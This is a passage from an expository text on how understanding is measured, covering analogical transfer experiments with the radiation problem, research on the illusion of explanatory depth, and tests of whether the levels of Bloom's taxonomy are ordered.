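where $b$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the chance of success for someone with very low proficiency, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises around $b$. The scale is continuous because the model assumes it is, so a good fit is not evidence against levels. The formula does show how steps and a smooth rise can coexist. When $a$ is very large, students fail a question (apart from lucky guesses) until they reach proficiency $b$, and then nearly always get it right. If 29 questions had such steps at 29 different points, the total score would still rise gradually.

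Something like this may happen with individual principles. When Hestenes interviewed the three graduate students who did not understand the third law, he led each to see that if a truck and car broke the law, they could speed themselves up without an outside push. All three then corrected their mistakes. Each may have taken a real step in understanding collisions, but it would have raised their scores on a 29-question test by only a few points.

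## Carrying a solution to a new problem: the radiation experiments

The physics professors sorted problems by principle without having to solve them. Transfer requires more, because a person has to use the solution to one problem to solve another that may look nothing like it. Psychologists have often studied transfer with a puzzle from Karl Duncker, whose work on problem-solving appeared in English in 1945.

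A patient has a stomach tumour and will die unless the doctor destroys it, but surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. If the tumour dies at 100 units and healthy tissue survives up to 20, five rays of 20 units will work, as long as they cross only at the tumour. Radiotherapists do something similar when they move the source of radiation around the patient. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants arrived at this answer, and both needed prompting.

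Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tried to help people find the solution by having them read a war story. A general could capture a dictator's fortress with his whole army, but the dictator has mined the roads so that only small groups can pass safely. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
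|---|---|
| A general has an army | A doctor has rays |
| The fortress is in the middle of the country | The tumour is inside the body |
| Villages surround the fortress | Healthy tissue surrounds the tumour |
| The whole army could take the fortress but would set off the mines | Strong rays could destroy the tumour but would also destroy the tissue |
| A small group can pass but can't take the fortress | A weak ray does no harm but can't destroy the tumour |
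| Many roads lead to the fortress | (not mentioned) |
| Small groups take different roads and arrive together | Weak rays come from different directions and meet at the tumour |

According to Gick and Holyoak, the solver pictures the story and the problem, matches the parts of one to the parts of the other, and then fills in what the problem lacks. Once the solver has matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays, dividing the army suggests dividing the rays.

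The story and the radiation problem don't match exactly. Nothing in the problem corresponds to the roads, so the solver has to realise that rays can enter the body from many sides. The mines would also destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue. The two match again if both are described more loosely, as cases where full force can't be used, but a description can be too loose to help. One participant who read a version in which the general finds an open road concluded only that the general had extra information and the doctor didn't.

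### Having a solution and noticing that it applies

In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 143 students worked from booklets. Those who had a story could reread it at any time and were told that it might give them hints. Of the students with the fortress story, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8 per cent of those with no story. A third group read about a general who splits up his army so that the whole country can see a parade. He uses the same tactic for a quite different problem, and 49 per cent of this group still proposed converging rays. Many people could evidently borrow the tactic without matching the two problems in detail.

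Another experiment made the story harder to connect with the problem. Students memorised the fortress story between two unrelated ones, about wine merchants and identical twins, for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break they tried the radiation problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved it. Without the hint, only three of 15 did, and two of them gave partial answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 propositions.

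The students without the hint therefore had the solution in memory but mostly failed to notice that it applied. Removing the other two stories seemed to help somewhat, with 41 per cent solving the problem before any hint. Starting work on the radiation problem before reading the story made no difference. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give typical solution rates of about 10 per cent with no story, 30 per cent with a story and 75 per cent after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped significantly.

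But the hint makes the problem much easier, because it leaves the student with three stories to try, whereas in ordinary life almost anything she remembers might be relevant. Gick and Holyoak acknowledged this. Their 92 per cent figure measures how well people apply a solution once somebody has told them roughly where to look.

### Comparing two stories

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make the connection easier to notice. Having people summarise a single story, or adding a diagram or a statement of the principle behind it, did little good. Having people read two stories and describe how they were alike worked better. The second story could be about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze at the same time. Many people then formed a *schema*, a general description of a type of problem and its solution.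 The better the schema, the more likely they were to solve the radiation problem. The diagrams and statements of principle also helped when people read two stories.

People might have gained from comparing the stories or simply from reading two of them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated these possibilities with 77 students, who all read two stories. For half the students, one story was unrelated to converging forces.

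| What students read | Compared the stories? | Solved before hint | Solved in total, including after hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant stories | yes | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories | no | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant, one unrelated | yes | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant, one unrelated | no | 25% | 30% |

Among students with two relevant stories, comparing them nearly tripled the share who solved the problem unaided but made no difference to the total. Comparison seems to have helped them notice the connection without making them better at applying the solution. In the bottom row the hint barely helped, which complicates the usual account. Catrambone and Holyoak suspect that these students hadn't thought about the story enough to use it, even when directed to it. The percentages are rough, since each group had only about 19 students.

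In their next experiment, comparing the stories no longer helped students solve the problem without a hint. The students spent half an hour between the stories and the problem filling in a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Before the hint, 11 per cent of those who had compared the stories solved the problem, against 10 per cent of the others. People given no story do about as well. After a week the figures were 7 and 6 per cent. The hint raised all four figures considerably, so the students still remembered the stories. Other researchers had already found that transfer without a hint disappeared when a new experimenter presented the problem, and Needham and Begg (1991) add that the ink and typeface in that study had changed too.

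Catrambone and Holyoak then strengthened the teaching. In their last experiment, 23 students studied three stories, the third about an aquarium, and answered detailed questions about what the stories had in common. The radiation problem was also reworded to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". A week later, the students spent 15 minutes on another task and then tried the problem, and 74 per cent solved it without a hint. In an earlier experiment none of 16 students who hadn't read the stories solved it, so the teaching plainly worked. But because Catrambone and Holyoak had changed several things together, they couldn't tell which mattered. Some of their questions also asked why it was important that the soldiers and the water arrived at the same time, which comes close to telling students the principle.

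A 2013 meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and two colleagues combined 57 experiments on learning by comparing cases. Learners who compared cases scored about half a standard deviation higher, on average, than those who studied cases in other ways or had ordinary teaching. That average covers many kinds of test, so it is stronger evidence for comparison as a way of teaching than for far transfer.

### How far a solution has to travel

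Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of dispute over far transfer made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. Their scheme separates content (what a person transfers) from context (how far the new situation is from the old one). Content has three dimensions. The first is the type of skill, which may be a fixed procedure, a way of representing something or a general principle. The second is the improvement researchers look for, such as speed, accuracy or a better approach. The third is the demand on memory, since a person may only have to carry out a method she is told to use, or may also have to recall several methods and recognise the right one.

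Context has six dimensions, each running from near to far: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting and the medium (such as writing or speech). If a student learns something in a biology lesson and uses it in botany the next morning, that is a near transfer. Using it years later in a game on the beach would be far on several of these dimensions.

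Gick and Holyoak gave a hint to 12 students but not to another 15, and kept the stories, setting and problem the same. Of the students with the hint, 92 per cent solved the problem, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. The hint changed only the demand on memory, so this difference measures the effect of that demand.

Holyoak and Koh varied the context more. Their students had discussed the radiation problem in class and used a psychology textbook that explained it. Three to seven days later, the students came to a laboratory and read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would break the glass, and a weak one would do neither. Without any hint, 81 per cent of the 21 students proposed using several weak lasers. Only one of 10 students whose classes used other textbooks did.

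| | Fortress story among others, no hint (1980) | Three stories compared (1989) | Textbook to light bulb (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | war to medicine | war, firefighting and an aquarium to medicine | medicine to a physics laboratory |
| Time | minutes | one week | three to seven days |
| Place | same session | two experimental sessions | class and textbook to laboratory |
| Purpose | memorising, then solving | comparing stories, then solving | studying for a course, then solving |
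| Solved without a hint | 20% | 74% | 81% |

In all three studies, people had to recall a principle and recognise that it applied to the new problem. They mostly read text and wrote their answers, so none of the studies tested transfer between very different media.

Students did worse in the study that was nearer in time and place. The light bulb study was farther in both but nearer in subject, since a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. So there is no single answer to which study involved farther transfer, just as there was none to which fire investigator understood the fire better. The 1989 students also had far more teaching than the 1980 students, so their success doesn't show that a week's delay is harmless in general. Barnett and Ceci conclude that researchers shouldn't estimate one average effect for far transfer, and that nobody has tested some of the most important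 combinations.

### Whether transfer is rare

In a 1993 chapter of *Transfer on Trial*, Douglas Detterman argued that most experiments fail to find transfer, and that people manage it mainly when the two situations are very similar. Edward Thorndike had reached much the same conclusion at the start of the twentieth century. Detterman also objected that researchers who do report transfer have often told people to use what they learned earlier. By this standard, students who solve the radiation problem after a hint are following an instruction, and only the 20 or 30 per cent who solve it unaided could count as showing transfer. He advised teachers to teach people the specific things they need to know.

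The light bulb result poses little problem for him, because a laser and an X-ray are so alike. The students who applied an idea from war to medicine a week later are harder for him to explain. He could answer that three stories and pointed questions amount to teaching the principle directly, which is what he recommends.

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz replied in 1999 that the tests were too narrow. People typically work alone, without books, colleagues or a second attempt, and have to answer from what they already know. Bransford and Schwartz proposed also testing *preparation for future learning*, meaning how well earlier learning helps a person learn something new. In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to save the bald eagle, and neither group produced an adequate plan. But when they listed questions to investigate, the children asked about individual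 eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and so seemed better prepared to learn about the problem.

Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested the proposal in 2004 with ninth-graders learning to compare scores from different distributions. Suppose Ana gets 80 on a test where the average is 70 and scores typically lie 10 points from it, and Ben gets 78 on a test where the average is 72 and scores typically lie 4 points from it. Ana is 10 points above average, which is one typical distance, and Ben is 6 points above, which is one and a half, so Ben did better relative to his class. Some students tried to invent their own way of making such comparisons, while the others learned a method from the teacher and practised it.

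Later all of them took a test that included a problem of this type in a new setting. Half of the students in each group also had a worked example earlier in the test, showing how to calculate the comparison. About 61 per cent of the students who had tried to invent a method and then saw the worked example solved the new problem. In each of the other three combinations of teaching and test, about 30 per cent did. Without the worked example, students who had tried to invent a method and students who had practised did equally well, so the kind of test Detterman had in mind would have found no difference between the two ways of teaching.

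Most of the inventors hadn't found a correct method, but trying may have shown them what a method had to achieve, so they saw the point of the example when they reached it. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, call this transferring knowledge *into* a situation to learn there, as opposed to transferring it *out* to solve a problem.

A sceptic can reply that the worked example taught the method the problem needed, so the inventors had only a short step to make. They might also have paid more attention to the example because they had recently struggled with the same question. *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) used a more ordinary test. It taught 128 adolescents about quantities such as density, the ratio of mass to volume. Some learned the formulas before working on a set of examples, and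 others had to invent formulas from the same examples before learning the correct ones. Both groups did equally well on word problems that used the formulas, but the inventors were more likely to see that unrelated topics, such as the stiffness of springs, also depended on a ratio.

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies that compared solving problems before instruction with solving them after it. Students who solved problems first did better on conceptual understanding and transfer, by about 0.36 standard deviations. This advantage is modest, and it doesn't mean most students transferred what they had learned.

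### A parallel dispute about memory

Memory researchers had already argued over whether one way of studying could be better than another regardless of the test. In 1972 Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed that people remember things better the more deeply they process them. Of three ways to process a printed word, noticing what it looks like is the shallowest, thinking about its sound is deeper, and thinking about its meaning is the deepest. Craik and Endel Tulving tested the idea in 1975 by asking people whether a word was in capitals, rhymed with another word or fitted a sentence. On a surprise test, people recognised far more of the words whose meaning they had considered than of the others.

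Alan Baddeley and other critics objected that nobody had a measure of depth apart from memory. If researchers call a task deep because people remember its words well, no result could disprove the claim that deep tasks improve memory. Craik and Tulving had tried using time as an independent measure, since deeper processing might take longer. But checking the order of vowels and consonants in a word took people longer than judging its meaning, and they remembered the word less well. It is still plausible that judging meaning is deeper, but researchers were ranking tasks by intuition.

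Donald Morris, Bransford and Jeffery Franks raised a different objection in 1977. They had people judge either whether a word fitted a sentence, which made them think about its meaning, or whether it rhymed with another word. On an ordinary recognition test, people recognised about 84 per cent of the words they had judged for meaning and 63 per cent of those they had judged for rhyme. Other people had to say which new words rhymed with a word they had studied. On that test, the "shallow" method of judging rhyme led to higher scores, about 49 per cent compared with 33 per cent after judging meaning. Morris and colleagues called the principle *transfer-appropriate processing*, meaning that studying works to the extent that it exercises what the test will require.

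Craik and Lockhart could point out that even when study and test matched, studying meaning led to a score of 84 per cent and studying rhyme to only 49. Meaning may therefore still have some advantage, but the two tests may also differ in difficulty, so the scores are hard to compare. In any case, the ranking of study methods depends on the test, which a scale of processing from shallow to deep doesn't predict.

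Needham and Begg found that people who had tried to solve or explain practice problems were better at solving new ones than people who had studied the same problems to memorise them, though the memorisers remembered the practice problems better. Gick and Holyoak's students had memorised the fortress story for a recall test. As Gick and Holyoak suggested, this may be part of why so few of them used it, since memorising a story directs attention to its details.

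### Failing to transfer and failing to understand

Failing the radiation problem without a hint is weak evidence that someone didn't understand the fortress story. The students who failed it in 1980 remembered the story as well as those who had the hint, nearly all of whom succeeded. Failing after a hint is stronger evidence, but someone who does so might still understand the general's tactic fully and know too little about rays. Duncker found that people seldom think of rays as something they can divide, and that more of them solved the problem when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

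One could reply that noticing is itself part of understanding. On Strevens's account, which ties grasp to recognition, a student who can't spot converging forces in a hospital grasps them less firmly than one who can. Catrambone and Holyoak's results give this some support. In their third experiment, students who compared the stories were more likely to solve the problem unaided if they had mentioned a relevant feature, such as forces arriving together (40 per cent, against 6 per cent of the rest). But transfer also fell sharply when a different experimenter came in, which is very unlikely to have made students understand converging forces any less. Unaided transfer seems to depend partly on understanding and partly on cues unrelated to it. A tester can separate the two as these researchers did, by giving the problem first without a hint and then with one.

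Transfer isn't proof of understanding either. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students first suggested their own solutions to the general's problem. Of the 24 who would have sent small groups down one road in succession, 10 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the rays out doesn't work, because the tissue in the way gets the same dose as the tumour. Those 10 students had carried an idea to a new problem without seeing what the result depended on. The half of the parade group who borrowed the general's tactic did much the same, but their idea happened to be a good one.

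"Transfer" is also a poor name for a single level of understanding, because the new task can be very similar to the practised one or very different from it. Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard found in a 2018 meta-analysis that practising with test questions improved performance on different questions by 0.40 standard deviations on average. The gains were clear when only the format changed or when the new questions asked for applications or inferences, but weak for material that people had read and not practised. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues reviewed meta-analyses of "brain training" and similar programmes in 2019. People got better at tasks like those they had practised, but gains on dissimilar tasks were about zero after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished results. Researchers don't always say which kind of transfer they mean, and Dinsmore (2014) cites a review of transfer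 studies published between 2003 and 2009, many of which did not define the term.

Noticing and applying seem to differ in kind, because comparing stories improved one and not the other. But the distances of transfer don't form ordered steps, since a task can be near in subject and far in time. The guest who moves from the kitchen to the building site stays within one subject but moves some distance in place, time and purpose. Anyone who ranks "can transfer" above "can explain" has to decide which of these distances counts.

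## Rating one's own understanding: the illusion of explanatory depth

The tests described so far need someone to write the questions and judge the answers. Asking people how well they understand something takes much less work, and teachers do it when they ask a class whether everyone has followed. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of how things work, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

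### Zippers, capital cities and film plots

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to use a seven-point scale. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a crossbow to show what sort of explanation deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7. People then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way. Ratings fell after people wrote their explanations, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*.

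Someone explaining a zipper might write that the slider brings two rows of teeth together and they lock. Explaining why they lock is harder. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and the slider brings the rows in at an angle so that each bump fits into the next hollow. A person can use zippers for thirty years without needing to know this.

The drop in ratings is usually modest. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people in the United States and Canada about six devices, including zippers and helicopters. People's ratings of how well they understood the device they explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

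Rozenblit and Keil found that ratings of other kinds of knowledge fell little or not at all when people had to name capital cities, retell film plots or describe procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence should have affected these too, so they concluded that causal knowledge is a special case. One plausible reason is that people can easily check whether they know a capital, since a name either comes to mind or doesn't. An explanation can always go into finer detail, so people have no sign that theirs has stopped too early.

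*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) found much the same pattern, with no drop in ratings for procedures and a much smaller drop for facts and stories. But in Meyers's later thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, ratings fell for familiar films, though again not for common procedures. The exception for procedures has held up better than the one for stories, perhaps because people who cook pasta, for example, regularly find out whether they can do it.

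### Why people rate themselves too highly

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake knowing the outline of how something works for knowing the details. Someone who knows that a toilet's handle releases water and that the tank refills may think they know how the mechanism does this. Everyday language encourages the mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and usually means "Which buttons do I press?"

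People may also mistake what they can see in an object for what they remember about it. A bicycle's chain and pedals are visible, so someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal about it and may assume she already knew it. Rozenblit and Keil therefore expected people to overrate their understanding more for devices with visible parts than for devices such as computers, whose workings are hidden.

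Steven Sloman and his colleagues suggest that other people's knowledge contributes to the illusion. Nearly everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few could say why. The rest may still feel that they understand it because somebody else does. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in 2016 with invented phenomena, which nobody could have known about beforehand. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to obtain.

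Relying on others in this way can be sensible. Keil argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, but that scientists may not be so different and succeed by drawing on what others know. A householder who knows only that the breaker protects the wiring knows enough to call an electrician. She goes wrong if she then rates her own understanding as though it included the electrician's knowledge.

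### Explaining a policy

People may overrate their understanding of taxes as well as zippers, and this could affect how they vote. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After people explained how a policy would work, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 3 is the strongest view for or against, the average for those who gave their opinion both before and after explaining fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

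In a second experiment, some people explained the policies and others listed reasons for their opinions. Ratings of understanding fell less among those who listed reasons, and their opinions didn't change. But the experiment had only 112 usable participants, and the difference in opinion change between the groups was of borderline statistical significance.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated that experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and ran a third, with 343 people, about donations to campaign groups. People again reported less understanding after explaining, but their opinions did not become reliably more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found more extreme opinions among people who had set out their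 understanding.

The fall in ratings has therefore been much easier to reproduce than its effect on political views. That doesn't make the ratings meaningless, because people can base a view about taxes on their values and hold it just as strongly after finding that they can't explain how the taxes work.

### Whether any task would lower the ratings

People may lower their ratings of their own understanding whenever they are given a task and then asked again, whether or not the task involves explaining. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having some people copy out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Everyone rated their understanding of six items before and after the task, including items they hadn't explained.

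| Items rated | Item the person explained | Items the person didn't explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| Devices, natural events and politics | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

Copying a paragraph about curtains and a desk lowered people's ratings of how well they understood zippers by about half as much as explaining did. Many earlier experiments would therefore have found a smaller drop whatever people did between the ratings, so studies without a comparison group overstate the effect of explaining. In the second experiment, the rating of the explained item fell only 0.06 points more than the ratings of items in the copying group.

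More surprisingly, people also lowered their ratings for items they had not tried to explain. Those who had struggled to explain a speedometer lowered their ratings for snow, although they had learned nothing new about snow. Meyers and colleagues think that failing to explain one thing may make people feel ignorant in general. In earlier work, they found that after people tried to explain something, even something irrelevant, their opinions on economic questions moved more towards those of economists than towards those of the public.

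But copying is easy, so this comparison doesn't show how a difficult task that involves no explaining, such as a page of hard sums, would affect ratings. An unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg, an easy task, could lower people's ratings of their understanding of other things. But when Meyers mixed common procedures in with the other items, ratings didn't fall at all, which is hard to explain if any task is enough to lower them. In the experiment with mixed topics, people who explained speedometers even rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards, while lowering their other ratings.

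People might also change their minds about what the scale means. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people misread the first question. Someone who rates her understanding of a zipper 6 because she can use one, and then 3 because she can't explain how it works, may have answered two different questions correctly. To prevent this misreading, Meyers and colleagues told people before both ratings to judge whether they could state how each step causes the next, but the ratings still fell. In a follow-up described on the blog Skeptophilia, Rozenblit and Keil warned people in advance that they would have to explain the items, which made the drop smaller. Misreading the question probably accounts for some of the original effect.

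Wilson mentions *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. It can't easily explain why a whole group's average falls, because the same tendency would raise the low ratings. It would be a problem if experimenters asked people to explain only the items they had rated highest.

Trying to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it, and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things. Wilson's results suggest that this feeling can last. After a week, people's ratings of their own understanding were still partly reduced, both for devices they had explained and for devices they had never seen in the experiment. They may have learned how little they know, or learned to use the scale more strictly, and ratings alone can't distinguish the two.

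### What a self-rating measures

A fall in ratings shows that people changed their minds, but not that their first ratings were wrong or their second ones right. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines an illusion as a difference between a person's belief about her understanding and her actual understanding, so detecting one requires testing what she understands.

An experiment at the University of Liverpool used bicycles for such a test. People rated their knowledge of how bicycles work, added the pedals, chain and missing parts of the frame to a sketch, tried to pick the correct arrangement from sets of pictures, and then rated themselves again. Many drew the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Some drew a frame that joined the wheels, which would make steering impossible.

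| Group | First rating | Second rating | Drew at least one serious error | Correlation of errors with first rating | Correlation of errors with second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people who mostly cycled rarely or never | 4.6 | 4.5 | 44% | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| 94 similar people, told to think about how a bicycle works | 4.2 | 4.0 | 60% | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 68 experienced cyclists | 5.4 | 5.6 | 9% | −0.35 | −0.29 |

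Cyclists rated themselves higher than the others and made far fewer errors, and within each group people with higher ratings tended to make fewer mistakes. But a correlation of −0.43 means that the ratings account for less than a fifth of the variation in errors. The ratings also understate the difference between the groups. Cyclists rated themselves less than a point higher than the first group, which was almost five times as likely to draw a bicycle that wouldn't work. Poor drawing wasn't the main cause of the errors, because people made nearly as many when choosing between pictures.

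The accuracy of self-ratings also varies by topic. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty and effective medical drugs* reports an international survey in which over 70 per cent of people said they could explain climate change, and a similar share said they could explain healthy nutrition. When they had to pick the accepted definition and explanation from three options each, at least 63 per cent succeeded for nutrition but only 41 per cent for climate change. Self-reports alone would have shown little of this difference. Picking an explanation from a list is easier than giving one, so the true gap between what people say they can explain and what they can explain could be wider for both topics.

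A single number is an especially poor guide to levels of understanding. A guest who understands the wording of the householder's account of the tripped breaker, and can repeat it fluently, might give himself a 6. An electrician who is aware of everything she has left out, from motor surges to the breaker's tolerance, might give herself a 5. The scale measures only how much people think they understand, so it can't show that the guest knows only the words. The crossbow training was meant to help by tying the numbers to kinds of explanation, but people still have to judge whether they could produce the explanation, and they misjudge this.

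People might rate their understanding of something more accurately if they had to explain it first. In the bicycle experiment, drawing the parts did little to make the ratings more accurate. Compared with the first rating, the second was slightly more closely related to errors in one group and slightly less closely in the other two. But drawing a bicycle may reveal fewer gaps than writing out how it works, and nobody showed people the correct answer before they rated themselves again.

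Meyers's thesis has more encouraging evidence. He had ChatGPT mark the written explanations and found that people lowered their ratings more when their explanation was worse than their first rating had implied, but only for the item they had explained. Some of this correlation would appear anyway, because the drop in rating and the amount of overrating are both calculated from the first rating. Someone who ticks 6 by mistake instead of 4 will seem to have overrated herself by two points, and will then lower her rating when she corrects the slip.

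A tester has even less reason to trust the second rating for items the person hasn't explained. Someone who understands snow may lower her rating of it after failing to explain how a zipper works, which makes the rating less accurate. Explaining therefore seems useful mainly for the thing explained, and there the tester can mark the explanation instead of using the rating.

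## Grading questions: tests of Bloom's taxonomy

People judge their own understanding badly, so a tester usually has to set questions and decide what each one calls for. College examiners in the United States discussed this problem at a meeting in Boston in 1948. They wanted to exchange test questions, but teachers described their aims too vaguely for anyone to compare those aims. One teacher wanted students to "really understand", another wanted them to "internalize knowledge", and it was unclear whether the two meant the same thing. *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues, 1956) sorted such aims into six classes, now known as Bloom's taxonomy.

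*Knowledge*, the first class, is little more than remembering something roughly as one learned it. *Comprehension* means putting an idea into other words, explaining it or working out where it leads, and *application* means using it in a new situation. *Analysis* is breaking something into parts and seeing how they are related. *Synthesis* is producing something, such as an essay or a plan, and *evaluation* is judging something by its consistency or by outside standards. Here is one question for each class, all about bread dough.

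| Class | Question |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which gas does yeast give off in dough? |
| Comprehension | Explain in your own words why dough rises. |
| Application | A dough that rises in an hour in a warm kitchen has to wait until morning. Where should the baker leave it? |
| Analysis | A baker's salted dough, left by a window, rose less than her unsalted dough, left by the oven. She concludes that salt slows yeast. What is she assuming? |
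| Synthesis | Plan an experiment to find out how salt affects rising. |
| Evaluation | Here are two experiments on salt and yeast. Which gives better evidence, and why? |

Comprehension ranges from restating a sentence about yeast, which takes little more than parsing, to working out what would happen without yeast, which takes causal understanding. Application is close to what psychologists call transfer.

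A question's category also depends on who is answering it. A student who knows that cold slows yeast can work out that dough left to rise overnight should go in the fridge, but a student whose teacher discussed overnight dough last week can recall the answer. Bloom and colleagues conclude that nobody can classify a question without knowing or assuming what the students have met before.

### The claim that the classes build on one another

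Bloom and colleagues arranged the classes from simple to complex and thought each was likely to build on the ones before. They wrote that if behaviour of type A forms one class, the next consists of type AB and the one after that of type ABC. On a strict reading, the taxonomy is a cumulative hierarchy, in which nobody can apply an idea without comprehending it or comprehend it without knowing it.

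Their evidence came from their own examinations. Students did better on questions about a principle than on questions that also required them to apply it. When a simple test was compared with a more complex one, more students did well on the simple test and badly on the complex one than the reverse. They admitted that this evidence was "not entirely satisfactory", and it is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern appears whenever the complex test is harder, for whatever reason. If 80 per cent of students pass a knowledge test, 40 per cent pass an analysis test, and passing one has nothing to do with passing the other, then 48 per cent will pass only the knowledge test and 8 per cent only the analysis test.

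A baker who puts dough in the fridge overnight but can't say why dough rises seems to be a counterexample to the taxonomy's order, like the householder who learned by trial and error which appliances run together. Bloom and colleagues could reply that she is only remembering what bakers do, but if they could say that about every counterexample, no result could count against the order. A fair test therefore has to classify each question before anyone answers it.

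### Multiplying correlations

Researchers found a sharper prediction in the correlations between levels. If each level depends only on the one directly below, the link between distant levels has to pass through the levels in between. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be students' scores on the first three levels, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the first two levels correlate at 0.8, and the second and third at 0.7, then

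$$x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + e_2, \qquad x_3 = 0.7\,x_2 + e_3$$

where $e_2$ and $e_3$ stand for everything else that affects the scores and are unrelated to the levels below. Putting the first equation into the second gives $x_3 = 0.56\,x_1$ plus unrelated terms. The first and third levels should therefore correlate at $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

A higher correlation suggests that something is missing from the chain. If the correlation is 0.65, the best prediction of a student's third score is $0.25\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$. Her knowledge score then helps predict how well she applies ideas even when her comprehension score is known, as it would if the first level were directly linked to the third.

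But a common factor can produce the same result. If reading ability correlates at 0.8 with each of the three scores, and the scores have nothing else in common, every pair of scores will correlate at 0.64. In a chain, the first and third would correlate at $0.64 \times 0.64$, or about 0.41. An analyst might therefore infer a direct link between the first and third levels, although no level depends on any other.

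Imprecise tests can also mislead. Suppose the correlations between neighbouring tests are 0.8 and 0.7, and a fifth of the variation in scores on the middle test is luck. A perfect chain would then produce a correlation of $0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70$ between the first and third tests, rather than $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, because luck on the middle test weakens both neighbouring correlations but doesn't affect the correlation between the outer two. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable the middle test is before they can count a figure above 0.56 as evidence against the chain.

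Russell Kropp and Howard Stoker published results in 1966 from tests with questions at all six levels. According to *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (Larsen, Endo and Yee, 2022), the results suggested that the top two levels should be swapped, because synthesis was more complex than evaluation. That is plausible for the bread questions, since planning a good experiment on salt involves judging possible plans, and a student can judge someone else's experiment without being able to design one.

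Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, measured the links between neighbouring levels and between levels farther apart, then repeated the analysis with a measure of general ability included. Both kinds of link were "extremely dependent" on general ability. This fits the common-factor explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hierarchy. Tests of general ability often require people to analyse and infer, so controlling for general ability may also remove part of what the higher levels consist of. The finding is hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' view that tests of some complex abilities have relatively little to do with intelligence.

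G. M. Seddon reviewed the research in 1978 and concluded that nobody had shown whether the levels had the claimed order. Peter Hill and Barry McGaw returned to the question in 1981. According to Larsen and colleagues, Hill and McGaw found that knowledge seemed to belong to a different structure from the other levels, and that comprehension linked directly to analysis, bypassing application.

Bloom and colleagues had themselves cited evidence that scores on different objectives correlated very highly under one curriculum and hardly more than chance under another. If so, correlations may not be enough to test the taxonomy, because they may reflect how a particular school taught its students.

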